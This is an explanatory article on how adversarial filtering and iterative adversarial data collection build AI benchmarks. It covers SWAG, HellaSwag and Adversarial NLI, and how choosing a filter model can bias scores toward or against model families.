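# Retraining the filter model between collection rounds, and the risk of tuning a benchmark to one model family

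## How a model decides which test questions are kept

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmark builders test candidate questions on a model, discard the ones it answers correctly and keep the ones it gets wrong. This model is called the filter model, though papers also call it the adversary, the target model or the model in the loop. In the iterative version, the builders retrain the filter model on the questions it got wrong, collect a new batch using the retrained model as the filter, and repeat.

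The method produces hard tests quickly, but it bases each test on one model's mistakes, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A model from another developer may score higher because it is better at the task or only because it makes different mistakes.

### Why builders put a model in the loop

Static benchmarks, whose questions never change, were becoming saturated, meaning that the top models scored so close together, and so near the highest achievable score, that the benchmarks could no longer rank them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial NLI* that models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass humans on ImageNet, a set of photographs. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018, needed a harder successor, SuperGLUE, within about a year.

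Much of that acceleration came from a change in how developers train language models. They first train a model on a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then train it briefly on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of the same name, which needs only one extra output layer for each new task and raised the best GLUE score by 7.7 points to 80.5%. Facebook's RoBERTa, released in 2019, keeps BERT's design but was pretrained for longer on more text. XLNet, released by Carnegie Mellon and Google the same year, is also a transformer, but it learns in pretraining to predict words in shuffled orders.

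*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that SuperGLUE's organisers had to leave out most of the tasks researchers submitted, because BERT matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. Eight tasks remained with clear room for improvement, and by 2021 newer models had saturated all eight.

Benchmark saturation is still a problem. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Their recommendations include periodic refreshes and adversarial data collection.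 *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly describes the field's usual response as building harder benchmarks or continually updating existing ones. A benchmark is called dynamic if it keeps gaining new rounds of questions collected against newer models.

Saturation was a more serious problem because high scores often did not mean that models had mastered the task. The clearest evidence came from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open a given statement (the hypothesis). To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, researchers gave crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

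Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task is impossible to do as intended without the premises, but the classifier still labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

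The workers' writing habits made the labels predictable. They tended to use "nobody" or "never" when writing a contradiction. For a true statement they generalised, so that a dog on a beach became an animal outdoors. For a statement that might or might not be true, they added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts.

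Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set by whether the classifier had been right. One of the best NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The harder examples form a model-filtered test, with a crude word-based classifier as the filter model. But they doubted that deleting easy examples would fix the problem. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new clue.

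Replacing crowd workers with a language model has not removed the patterns that give away answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) notes that the equivalent probe for multiple-choice tests is to show only the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a visual test with ten options per question, when neither the image nor the question was shown. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) traces some options-only success to shallow cues and some to models inferring the missing question, which takes real ability, so such a score does not prove that half the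 questions are broken.

### Filtering a pool, or writing against a model

In adversarial filtering, a program runs the filter model over a ready-made pool of items and removes or replaces those the model handles easily. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *SWAG* for a procedure that removes stylistic give-aways from machine-written wrong answers.

In adversarial collection, people write new examples while seeing the filter model's answers. For an NLI test, a writer receives a premise and a target label, submits a hypothesis, and immediately sees whether the model got it wrong. If the model is wrong, other people check the writer's label. The fooling rate is the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and whose labels the checkers confirm.

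Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, distinguish the two methods by whether the question writer interacts with the model. A writer who notices that the model gets dates wrong can write more questions about dates. Filtering starts from a finished pool, so it can only find weaknesses that the pool's questions already test. Bowman and Dahl call both methods adversarial filtering, while Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, separates them and adds a newer variant in which builders drop questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly.

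Bowman and Dahl point out that keeping only the questions that the filter model gets wrong can leave a test without questions on skills that the task requires but the filter model already has. If the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation survive, and a later model that is bad at negation loses almost no points for it.

### Passes, rounds and replacements

Papers describe quite different procedures as iterative.

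One method is to filter a single pool of questions in repeated passes. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) split their questions at random on each pass, fine-tuned BERT on one part, and used it to replace the easily spotted wrong answers in the other. They reset BERT to its pretrained state before each pass, and nobody wrote new questions between passes in response to its errors.

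When builders retrain the filter model between rounds of collection, both the examples and the model change. In each round, people write examples to fool a fixed version of the model. The builders then add these examples to its training data, and the next round uses the retrained version. Nie and colleagues built their NLI benchmark this way. A trick that fooled the model in one round may fail in the next, which pushes writers to look for another.

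Builders can also replace the filter model with a newer one. HellaSwag used BERT in place of SWAG's group of small classifiers, which picked up on style. Unlike a retrained model, a replacement comes with its own pretraining, so its blind spots may be unrelated to its predecessor's.

Real projects mix these procedures. Nie and colleagues used BERT in their first round and RoBERTa in their second, and they also trained RoBERTa on the first round's examples. Any difference between the two rounds therefore reflects both the retraining and the change of model. Measuring the effect of retraining alone requires a comparison that keeps the underlying model the same.

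### What happens to two equal models

Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 questions, and 55 of those are the same questions. Then only A solves 15, only B solves 15, and neither solves the other 15. If A is the filter model and the benchmark keeps only the 30 questions A fails, A scores 0% and B, which solves 15 of them, scores 50%, even though the two models scored the same on the full set.

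A's score of zero doesn't measure its ability, because the selection rule guarantees that score. On NLI questions with three possible labels, A would do much worse than random guessing, which would score about 33%. Li proves a more general result for panels of models: when the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model's score is never higher with that model on the panel than with an outside model in its place.

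B's score is more informative. If the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, B would have solved about 70% of A's 30 failures, or 21, because it solved 70% of all the questions. It solved 15, or 50%. The 20-point gap reflects difficulty that A and B share.

The example also includes two more imaginary models, C and D. C comes from the same pretrained base as A and is equally good on the full set. D is a later, stronger release in A's line.

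| Model | Solved of all 100 | Solved of the 30 that A fails | Score on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the filter model | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| B, unrelated to A | 70 | 15 | 50% |
| C, same pretrained base as A | 70 | 6 | 20% |
| D, a stronger successor of A | 85 | 18 | 60% |

A low score on a filtered test has three possible explanations, and comparing A, B and C is enough to tell them apart. If the kept questions are harder for every model, B and C should drop together. If they are harder only for the exact model that filtered them, because they reflect quirks of its training run, B and C should both stay near 70%. If they are harder for the whole family, because they reflect something A learned in pretraining, C should drop while B does not. In the invented numbers, all three effects are present. Every model loses at least 20 points, C loses 30 more than B because it is related to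 A, and A loses 20 more than C because it did the filtering.

C loses the extra 30 points, a same-family penalty, because the filter model came from its own family. Models are in the same family if they share a pretrained base or belong to one developer's line. Sharing an architecture, the design of the network, is not enough. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but different developers pretrained them separately, so they count as two families.

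Each explanation has some evidence behind it. After filtering HellaSwag with BERT, Zellers and colleagues concluded that the test seemed to have become "adversarial for every other model" too, which supports the explanation that the remaining questions are harder for everyone. Bartolo and colleagues found that some of the difficulty was specific to the exact model used. They retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and the copy correctly answered nearly a fifth of the questions that had been selected because the original got them wrong.

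*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of a family effect. Filtering generally lowered scores across all the models tested, but most models also fell several places in the ranking when the filter model shared their pretrained base. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose grammar questions had to trick a panel of five models, includes a more direct check. Its builders rescored models on the questions that still qualified when the answers from their own family's panel member were ignored. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI gained, even when the builders left the panel member itself out of the family's average.

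### Stronger or merely different

Bowman and Dahl object that a model can top a filtered leaderboard by making either fewer errors than the filter model or different ones. B beats A by 50 points only because its errors are different, not because it is any better. Bowman and Dahl worry that this creates an incentive for developers to deliberately avoid the filter model's training data when pretraining a new model. The two models' mistakes would then overlap less often, and the new model could score higher without any progress on the task.

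A model's strength can also hide a family effect. D solves 85% of the full set but only 60% of the kept questions. An unrelated model of the same strength might have scored 75% on the kept questions, which would mean a same-family penalty of 15 points for D. A reader with only the filtered scores could miss this penalty because D still scores higher than the unrelated B.

This confound recurs with almost every filtered benchmark because the filter model has to exist before the test does. The models that researchers later compare with it are usually newer, and newer models are usually stronger. When one from another family does well, researchers can't easily tell whether it did so because it is stronger or because it differs from the filter model. Scores on an unfiltered sample of the same questions would help, because researchers could use them to compare equally able models from inside and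 outside the filter model's family. Adversarial collection often leaves no such sample. The test sets of Nie and colleagues, for instance, contain only examples that the filter model got wrong.

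## SWAG and HellaSwag: rebuilding a test after BERT solved it

SWAG, from 2018, was the first benchmark built by adversarial filtering. It tests whether a model can predict what happens next in a video. The model gets one caption and the opening words of the next, then chooses among four endings for the sentence. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

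The captions describe YouTube clips, from a collection called ActivityNet, and scenes from films. The right ending is normally the real next caption. Crowd workers were a risky source of wrong endings because their writing habits had already revealed the answers in NLI datasets, so Zellers and colleagues used a language model instead. Text from a language model also contains telltale patterns, and they designed adversarial filtering to remove them.

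### How the filtering worked

The generator was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which Zellers and colleagues trained first on books and then on captions. It produced 1,023 different endings for each context. A program assigned nine of them to the context as its current wrong answers and improved the selection in repeated passes. Each pass had four steps:

1. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
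2. Train a fresh classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the smaller part, look for easy wrong endings, meaning those that the classifier rates below the real one.
4. For each context, swap two of the easy endings for unused ones from the pool that the classifier rates higher.

Suppose the classifier rates the real ending above six of a context's nine wrong ones. The program replaces two of those six, and the next pass starts with a new random split and a new classifier. The passes continue until the classifiers do little better than chance. (AFLite, a later variant, deletes easy questions outright instead of swapping their wrong answers.)

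The filter model was an ensemble of four small models. The first used only the lengths of the texts and the probabilities the generator assigned them. The second averaged word representations, and the third, a small convolutional network, detected short phrases. The fourth was an LSTM that received the 100 most common words and only the part of speech of every other word. Zellers and colleagues chose models like these because they detect style, which should not predict what happens next in a video. For speed, the first 100 passes used only the length-and-probability model. Those passes barely lowered the ensemble's accuracy, which fell from about 60% to near chance only after the other three models were added to the filter.

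Behind the procedure is a formal definition. A dataset is adversarial for a classifier $f$ if $f$ fails to generalise even to test examples from the same source as its training examples. To measure this, take out one example, train $f$ on all the others, record its error on the missing one, and average over all $N$ examples:

$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^* = \arg\min_\theta L\big(f_\theta, \mathcal{D} \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

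Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. $\theta_i^*$ are the parameters of $f$ after training on every example except $i$. The dataset is adversarial when $I$ is high. Maximising $I$ directly is impractical, so the repeated 80/20 splits serve as a substitute.

The paper calls $f$ a model family, meaning every set of parameters that one classifier design can take, with no reference to shared pretraining. An ending that fools one trained copy by accident will probably be easy for a later copy trained on a different split, and so be filtered out. The remaining endings should be hard for any freshly trained copy of the same design, not just the exact model that filtered them. The definition does not cover other designs.

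Crowd workers checked the results by reading the real ending mixed with five of the surviving generated ones, labelling each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picking the best two. They put the real ending in the top two 74% of the time. Zellers and colleagues kept those questions but dropped any generated ending that a worker had called gibberish or ranked first. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions and cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

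The best model at release scored 59.2%. It combined ESIM, an existing NLI model, with word representations from ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network. Five crowd workers voting together scored 88% on a sample of 100 questions.

An LSTM with ELMo representations had already scored about 43% when given only the endings, where guessing would give 25%. ELMo had not been used in the filtering, and it evidently picked up something that the four small models had not detected. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because their filters used only the style of the second sentence.

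### What BERT had learned

BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two original versions, scored over 86% on SWAG later the same year. The SWAG paper's first author, serving as the expert, had scored 85% on 100 questions.

In the 2019 HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, could do so well on SWAG's video captions. BERT needed only 64 training questions to beat the best ELMo model, which had trained on the full set. But it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy, which they took as a sign that much of its skill came from fine-tuning on SWAG itself.

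They then trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of the questions. Accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8% when they removed the context and left just the four endings. It fell by less than 10 points when they kept the context but shuffled the words of each ending. With no context and shuffled words, BERT still scored 60.4%, higher than the best ELMo model's score on intact questions.

Some of the 74.8% may come from knowledge of the world rather than style. One of SWAG's wrong endings has someone riding a horse using a hose, which is improbable in any context, and rejecting it takes some knowledge of the world. The SWAG paper noted this and deliberately kept such endings. World knowledge is a weaker explanation for the shuffled version, where BERT was still right on well over half the questions, because shuffling preserves odd pairs of words like "horse" and "hose" but leaves little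 else to reason about.

The filter was an obvious possible reason for BERT's success on SWAG, since its four small style models could not detect everything that BERT could. To test whether a better filter would have been enough, Zellers and colleagues repeated the procedure on the ActivityNet captions with BERT-Large as the filter and SWAG's LSTM as the generator. BERT's accuracy stalled at about 75%, because filtering can only swap one ending for another from the same pool, and too few of the LSTM's endings could pass for human writing. When they generated the endings with GPT, OpenAI's 2018 transformer, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

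So the generator was also at fault. A stronger filter could not have rescued SWAG as long as the endings came from the LSTM.

### The rebuild

HellaSwag keeps SWAG's format. GPT writes the wrong endings, and BERT-Large filters them. Zellers and colleagues dropped the film descriptions, kept ActivityNet, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one example, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. In one of GPT's endings, she uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, and in another she gets into the bathtub with it. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

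Besides resetting BERT before each pass, Zellers and colleagues randomly varied the learning rate and whether they used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. This should have made it harder for an ending to survive only because of the quirks of one training run.

Longer endings were easier for both BERT and people to reject, because they gave the text generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. On WikiHow, BERT began at 70–90% accuracy, and filtering reduced this to 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three. Before any human checks, people scored 93.5% on the two-sentence WikiHow endings but only 60% on the shorter ActivityNet ones, many of which were good endings. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences for WikiHow and called this the "Goldilocks" zone, where people recognize the generated text as nonsense but BERT often does not.

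HellaSwag needed several rounds of human checks for its ActivityNet questions, replacing any generated ending that a worker rated as realistic. Human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, because some of the endings that had fooled it had also fooled people. The final test has 70,000 questions, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

Training on SWAG helped BERT-Large little on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6% overall and only 28% on the WikiHow part. Some of that drop comes from the change of subject matter. But a model trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, which were just as new to it, so new subject matter doesn't always cause such a large drop.

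### The filter model came first

BERT-Large had the best score of any model in the HellaSwag paper, even though it was the filter model. Being the filter model therefore doesn't necessarily lower a model's rank. The test-set scores below come from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept until 2024. Grover is a language model from their university.

| Model | Date of entry | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
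|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | May 2019 | 33.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT-Base | May 2019 | 40.5% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT (the generator) | May 2019 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large (the filter model) | May 2019 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Grover-Large | July 2019 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| Grover-Mega | July 2019 | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
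| GPT-4 (base model) | March 2023 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| Humans | – | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

ESIM+ELMo was not used in the filtering, yet its accuracy fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. This is the best evidence in the paper that the new endings were harder for models in general.

BERT-Large avoided a score of zero because the filter selected wrong answers rather than discarding the questions that BERT got right. Such a filter can normally push a model's score no lower than 25%, the level of random guessing. The human checks then removed some of the endings that had fooled BERT, and the BERT on the leaderboard had trained for ten passes over the data, compared with three during filtering.

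BERT-Large could have lost points for being the filter model and still ranked first, because it has about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base or GPT.

BERT-Base and GPT are a fairer comparison because they are the same size. BERT-Base belongs to the filter model's family. When BERT came out, BERT-Base scored 81.6% on SWAG's development set and GPT scored 78.0% on its test set. On HellaSwag, GPT is ahead by 1.2 points. A same-family penalty could explain this reversal, but a change of source text could also reorder two models with such close scores.

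BERT-Base leads GPT by 1.9 points on ActivityNet, but GPT leads by 2.8 on WikiHow, and the pattern is the same on the validation set. BERT was the filter for both sources, so a fixed penalty for being the filter can't explain the split. Zellers and colleagues suggested that GPT's left-to-right reading might suit WikiHow's long passages better than BERT's bidirectional reading. But RoBERTa, which is also bidirectional, scored 90.9% on WikiHow two months later, so reading in both directions is clearly not a great handicap there, at least for a model with more pretraining.

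GPT's score is also hard to compare with other models' scores because GPT generated the wrong endings. It might rate its own sentences as unusually plausible and choose them too often, which would lower its score. Fine-tuning might instead train it to distinguish its own text from human writing, which would raise its score. Either effect could easily be larger than the 1.2-point gap between GPT and BERT-Base. Avoiding this problem would require wrong endings from a third model.

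Zellers and colleagues came closer to isolating the filter's effect in a side experiment. They made several versions of the WikiHow questions, each with a different filter model and none with human checks, and scored BERT-Large on all of them. BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base was the filter and about 40% when BERT-Large was the filter. Much of the difficulty therefore did not carry over from the smaller BERT to the larger one, even though Google had pretrained both in the same way. The experiment can't show how much of this was because BERT-Large is a better model and how much was because it is a different one. Zellers and colleagues also didn't score a model from outside the BERT family on every version, so the difficulty that did carry over could be general or specific to BERT models.

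### Two months until RoBERTa

The first entries on the HellaSwag leaderboard date from 19 May 2019. RoBERTa's score of 85.2% is dated 25 July, three days before the start of the conference where Zellers and colleagues published the paper.

Zellers and colleagues extrapolated in the paper from the computing power used to train existing models. They estimated that reaching human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of pretraining on a single graphics processor, or over 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. GPT-4's base model came within 0.3 points of the human score in March 2023.

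RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so the architecture did not keep BERT's score below 50%. The 38-point jump is otherwise hard to interpret, because RoBERTa was pretrained for longer and is a separate checkpoint from BERT, and either difference could have raised its score.

Whether a model scored higher on ActivityNet or WikiHow seems to depend more on its strength than its family. The four weaker models in the table, GPT, ESIM+ELMo and the two BERTs, all did better on ActivityNet, while all the stronger models did better on WikiHow, as people do. If WikiHow had been hard only for BERT's family, GPT and ESIM+ELMo should have scored higher on it than on ActivityNet. GPT's result is less clear evidence, though, because GPT was also the generator.

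Developers still report HellaSwag scores, mostly for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 88.0% for DeepSeek's largest new base model and 86.4% for its predecessor. In *Think Twice* (2026), which compares much smaller open base models, most HellaSwag scores are between 75% and 81%.

Other recent scores are at the human level. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues report validation-set scores of 95.5% for Jev, a commercial model that only picks from fixed options, and 94.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They advise caution with results on long-established English benchmarks, because the questions may have been in the training data.

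A 27-billion-parameter Qwen's higher score doesn't show that it has far more common sense than DeepSeek's largest base model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, because the testing method can change scores a lot. Deußer and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and showed them all four endings together. Another common method is to score each ending separately by the probability the model assigns it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 84% when rating endings separately and 92% when choosing among all four. For OLMo 2, a similar-sized model, the two methods gave almost the same result.

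### Errors in HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 validation questions for flaws.

| Flaw | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A wrong ending is garbled or makes no sense in itself | 85.1% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the context | 30.9% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the right ending | 24.1% |
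| More than one ending is correct | 8.0% |
| The official answer is not the best one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. In an earlier blog post, Edwin Chen estimated from 300 questions that 36% contained errors.

Some figures in the table are more reliable than others. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed only 40% of the time on whether a wrong ending was nonsense in itself. Gemini's judgments matched one person's on 79% of the questions and the other's on 47%, so the 85.1% depends heavily on whose idea of nonsense is used. On grammar, the two people agreed in 73–86% of cases. The 1.1% may be too low because the instructions to Gemini included the official answer, which could have biased it towards agreeing.

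Chizhov and colleagues also tested models with the context removed, an experiment that doesn't rely on Gemini's judgement. It resembles the one that had exposed SWAG, except that they did not train the models on the endings first. Qwen 2.5 chose the right ending for 92% of the full questions and 70% of the questions without context. For about 18% of the questions, all ten models tested chose the right ending without context.

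On average, the models gave the same answer to 68% of questions with and without the context. Many of these answers were wrong, so memorised answer keys are not the main explanation. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context plays no decisive role for most questions. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a model may use the context when it has it and still reach the same answer from the endings alone. Still, a model that hasn't seen the context should not be able to solve 70% of a test about what happens next.

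Part of the disagreement is about what a wrong answer should be. Zellers and colleagues wanted endings that people would find ridiculous but BERT would not reject, whereas Chizhov and colleagues want every ending to be sensible in itself and wrong only for its context. The critics have a strong case by the HellaSwag paper's own reasoning, which treated a high score without context as evidence of bias in SWAG's endings. Current models can detect flaws in GPT's sentences that BERT often missed in 2019.

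Other researchers have built new versions, such as *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a bilingual benchmark for testing how robust models' commonsense reasoning is.

### The case for benchmarks that evolve

Zellers and colleagues anticipated that future models might "answer correctly only by picking up on spurious patterns". They proposed repeating the process, using the best available generator and filter to build a new dataset in the same format and see where models fail. In their view, a benchmark has to change along with the models it measures, and the underlying task is solved only when nobody can build another version that is easy for people and hard for models.

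The argument is weak in one respect, because the filter model's own low score on a new version can't show that the task is unsolved. HellaSwag supports the argument's conclusion better than this objection suggests, since models outside the filter's family also scored under 50% while people scored 95.6%. RoBERTa's rapid improvement then weakened that conclusion. Either the remaining task was much smaller than it had looked in May 2019, or RoBERTa had found new shortcuts, and the leaderboard score alone was not enough to tell which.

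The cycle can also stop because of the generator, which must be good enough to fool the filter but bad enough that people notice its mistakes. GPT was already close to the upper limit on short captions, where people initially scored 60%. Zellers and colleagues accepted this dependence on the generator and wrote that "until generation is solved, commonsense NLI will remain unsolved". But once a generator writes endings that people accept as correct, a builder has no wrong answers left to filter, even if models haven't learned to tell good endings from bad.

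Nie and colleagues avoided this limit by giving the generator's job to people.

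## Adversarial NLI: three rounds against a retrained model

Nie and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write the questions that became Adversarial NLI, or ANLI. They collected the questions in three rounds and used a stronger filter model each time. Each round has its own training, development and test sets, so researchers can still score a new model separately on each filter model's mistakes. (A development set is held out from training like a test set, but researchers may use it for tuning and for studying errors.)

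### How one round worked

The writer received a passage of a few sentences and a target label. The instructions described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. After submitting a hypothesis, the writer saw the probability that the filter model assigned to each label. If the model's answer matched the target, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Once the model got a hypothesis wrong, the writer explained why they thought it had failed.

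In one third-round example, the passage is a news story about a biker who hit a lamppost. The hypothesis was "The Lamppost was stationary", which is definitely correct because, as the writer explained, lampposts don't typically move. The filter model predicted that the passage neither supported nor contradicted it.

Two other workers then checked the label. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a confirmed model error. If they split, a third worker decided. If two checkers agreed on a label different from the writer's, the example went only into the training data. If nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. They paid a bonus for each confirmed error and raised the basic pay as the rounds got harder.

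The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. Some of the test questions come from workers whose writing never appears in the training data, so a model can't score higher on those questions by learning the writers' habits.

Everything else went into the training sets, including the examples that the filter model had answered correctly. The fooling rates imply that confirmed errors made up about a tenth of the training data or less. But when Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of either confirmed errors or unverified examples, the confirmed errors helped much more. In the later rounds, training on unverified examples left the model at chance level.

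After each round, Adversarial NLI trained a new filter model on the new examples and older NLI data, then began the next round with new passages.

### The three filter models

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five other sources |
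| Test questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Fooling rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% (Wikipedia part: 6.9%) |
| Tries per success, mean | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 (Wikipedia part: 7.4) |
| Tries per success, median | 2 | 4 | 4 (Wikipedia part: 5) |

FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and Nie and colleagues converted it to the NLI format. Round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, WikiHow articles, and the longer passages from RTE, an older NLI test.

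Each ensemble contained several copies of RoBERTa trained on the same data with different random seeds. The system picked one copy at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit one copy's quirks. All the copies came from the same pretrained RoBERTa, so the ensemble did not protect against weaknesses shared by the whole family. Nie and colleagues suggested trying ensembles of more varied architectures. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) also suggested more diverse ensembles in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a study of the kinds of inference in ANLI.

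The large drop in the fooling rate after round 1 can't be credited to retraining alone, because the model also changed. The higher limit on tries may have contributed too. Writers could now make ten attempts on a passage where the model was hard to fool, and every failed attempt counts as an example the model got right.

The change from round 2 to the Wikipedia part of round 3 is a better measure of the effect of retraining, because the pretrained model, the source of the passages and the limit on tries all stayed the same. The fooling rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, and the median number of tries rose from four to five. If the writers were equally good in both rounds, retraining on 45,000 more examples made RoBERTa somewhat harder to fool. On round 3's new sources the fooling rate was about 9%, higher than in round 2, so much of the improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar text.

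### How each family scored

Nie and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on all three rounds after various amounts of training. In the table, "everything" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 filter) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
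| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| BERT | Everything | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa (round 2 filter) | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 filter) | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1–2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa | Everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | Everything | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

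RoBERTa is normally stronger than BERT. Trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 90.8% on MultiNLI's development set, compared with 86.7% for BERT. But with the same training, BERT beat RoBERTa by 3.5 points on round 2 and 6.7 points on round 3.

All four of those ANLI scores are below chance, so they don't show that BERT was good at these questions. The hypotheses mislead a model that scores well below chance, so it tends to choose the same wrong labels as the filter model. BERT just made fewer of those mistakes.

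The RoBERTa in this comparison had never trained on FEVER or ANLI, so it was not the filter model and can help separate the three explanations for a low score. On round 3 the filter model scored 20.4%, the RoBERTa with ordinary training 22.1% and BERT 28.8%. Belonging to the filter model's family lowered the score by nearly seven points, and being the exact filter model lowered it by less than two more. BERT still scored below chance, so some examples that fooled the filter model also fooled a model from another family. On round 2 being the exact filter model mattered more, with scores of 19.3%, 25.4% and 28.9% in the same order.

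The filter ensembles scored above zero because each question had to fool only the copy that the system picked for that turn. Their scores of around 20% are close to what Bartolo and colleagues found when they retrained a filter model with a new seed. Nie and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the writers had found weaknesses of the "model class" rather than of one copy.

With both models trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1 but trailed it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3. RoBERTa also beat XLNet by 1.4 points on MultiNLI with the same training, so XLNet was not the stronger model in general. The 1.8-point gap could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 questions, but the ten-point swing between rounds 1 and 3 is harder to attribute to chance. That swing coincides with the change of filter model from BERT, which shares RoBERTa's architecture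 but was pretrained separately, to RoBERTa.

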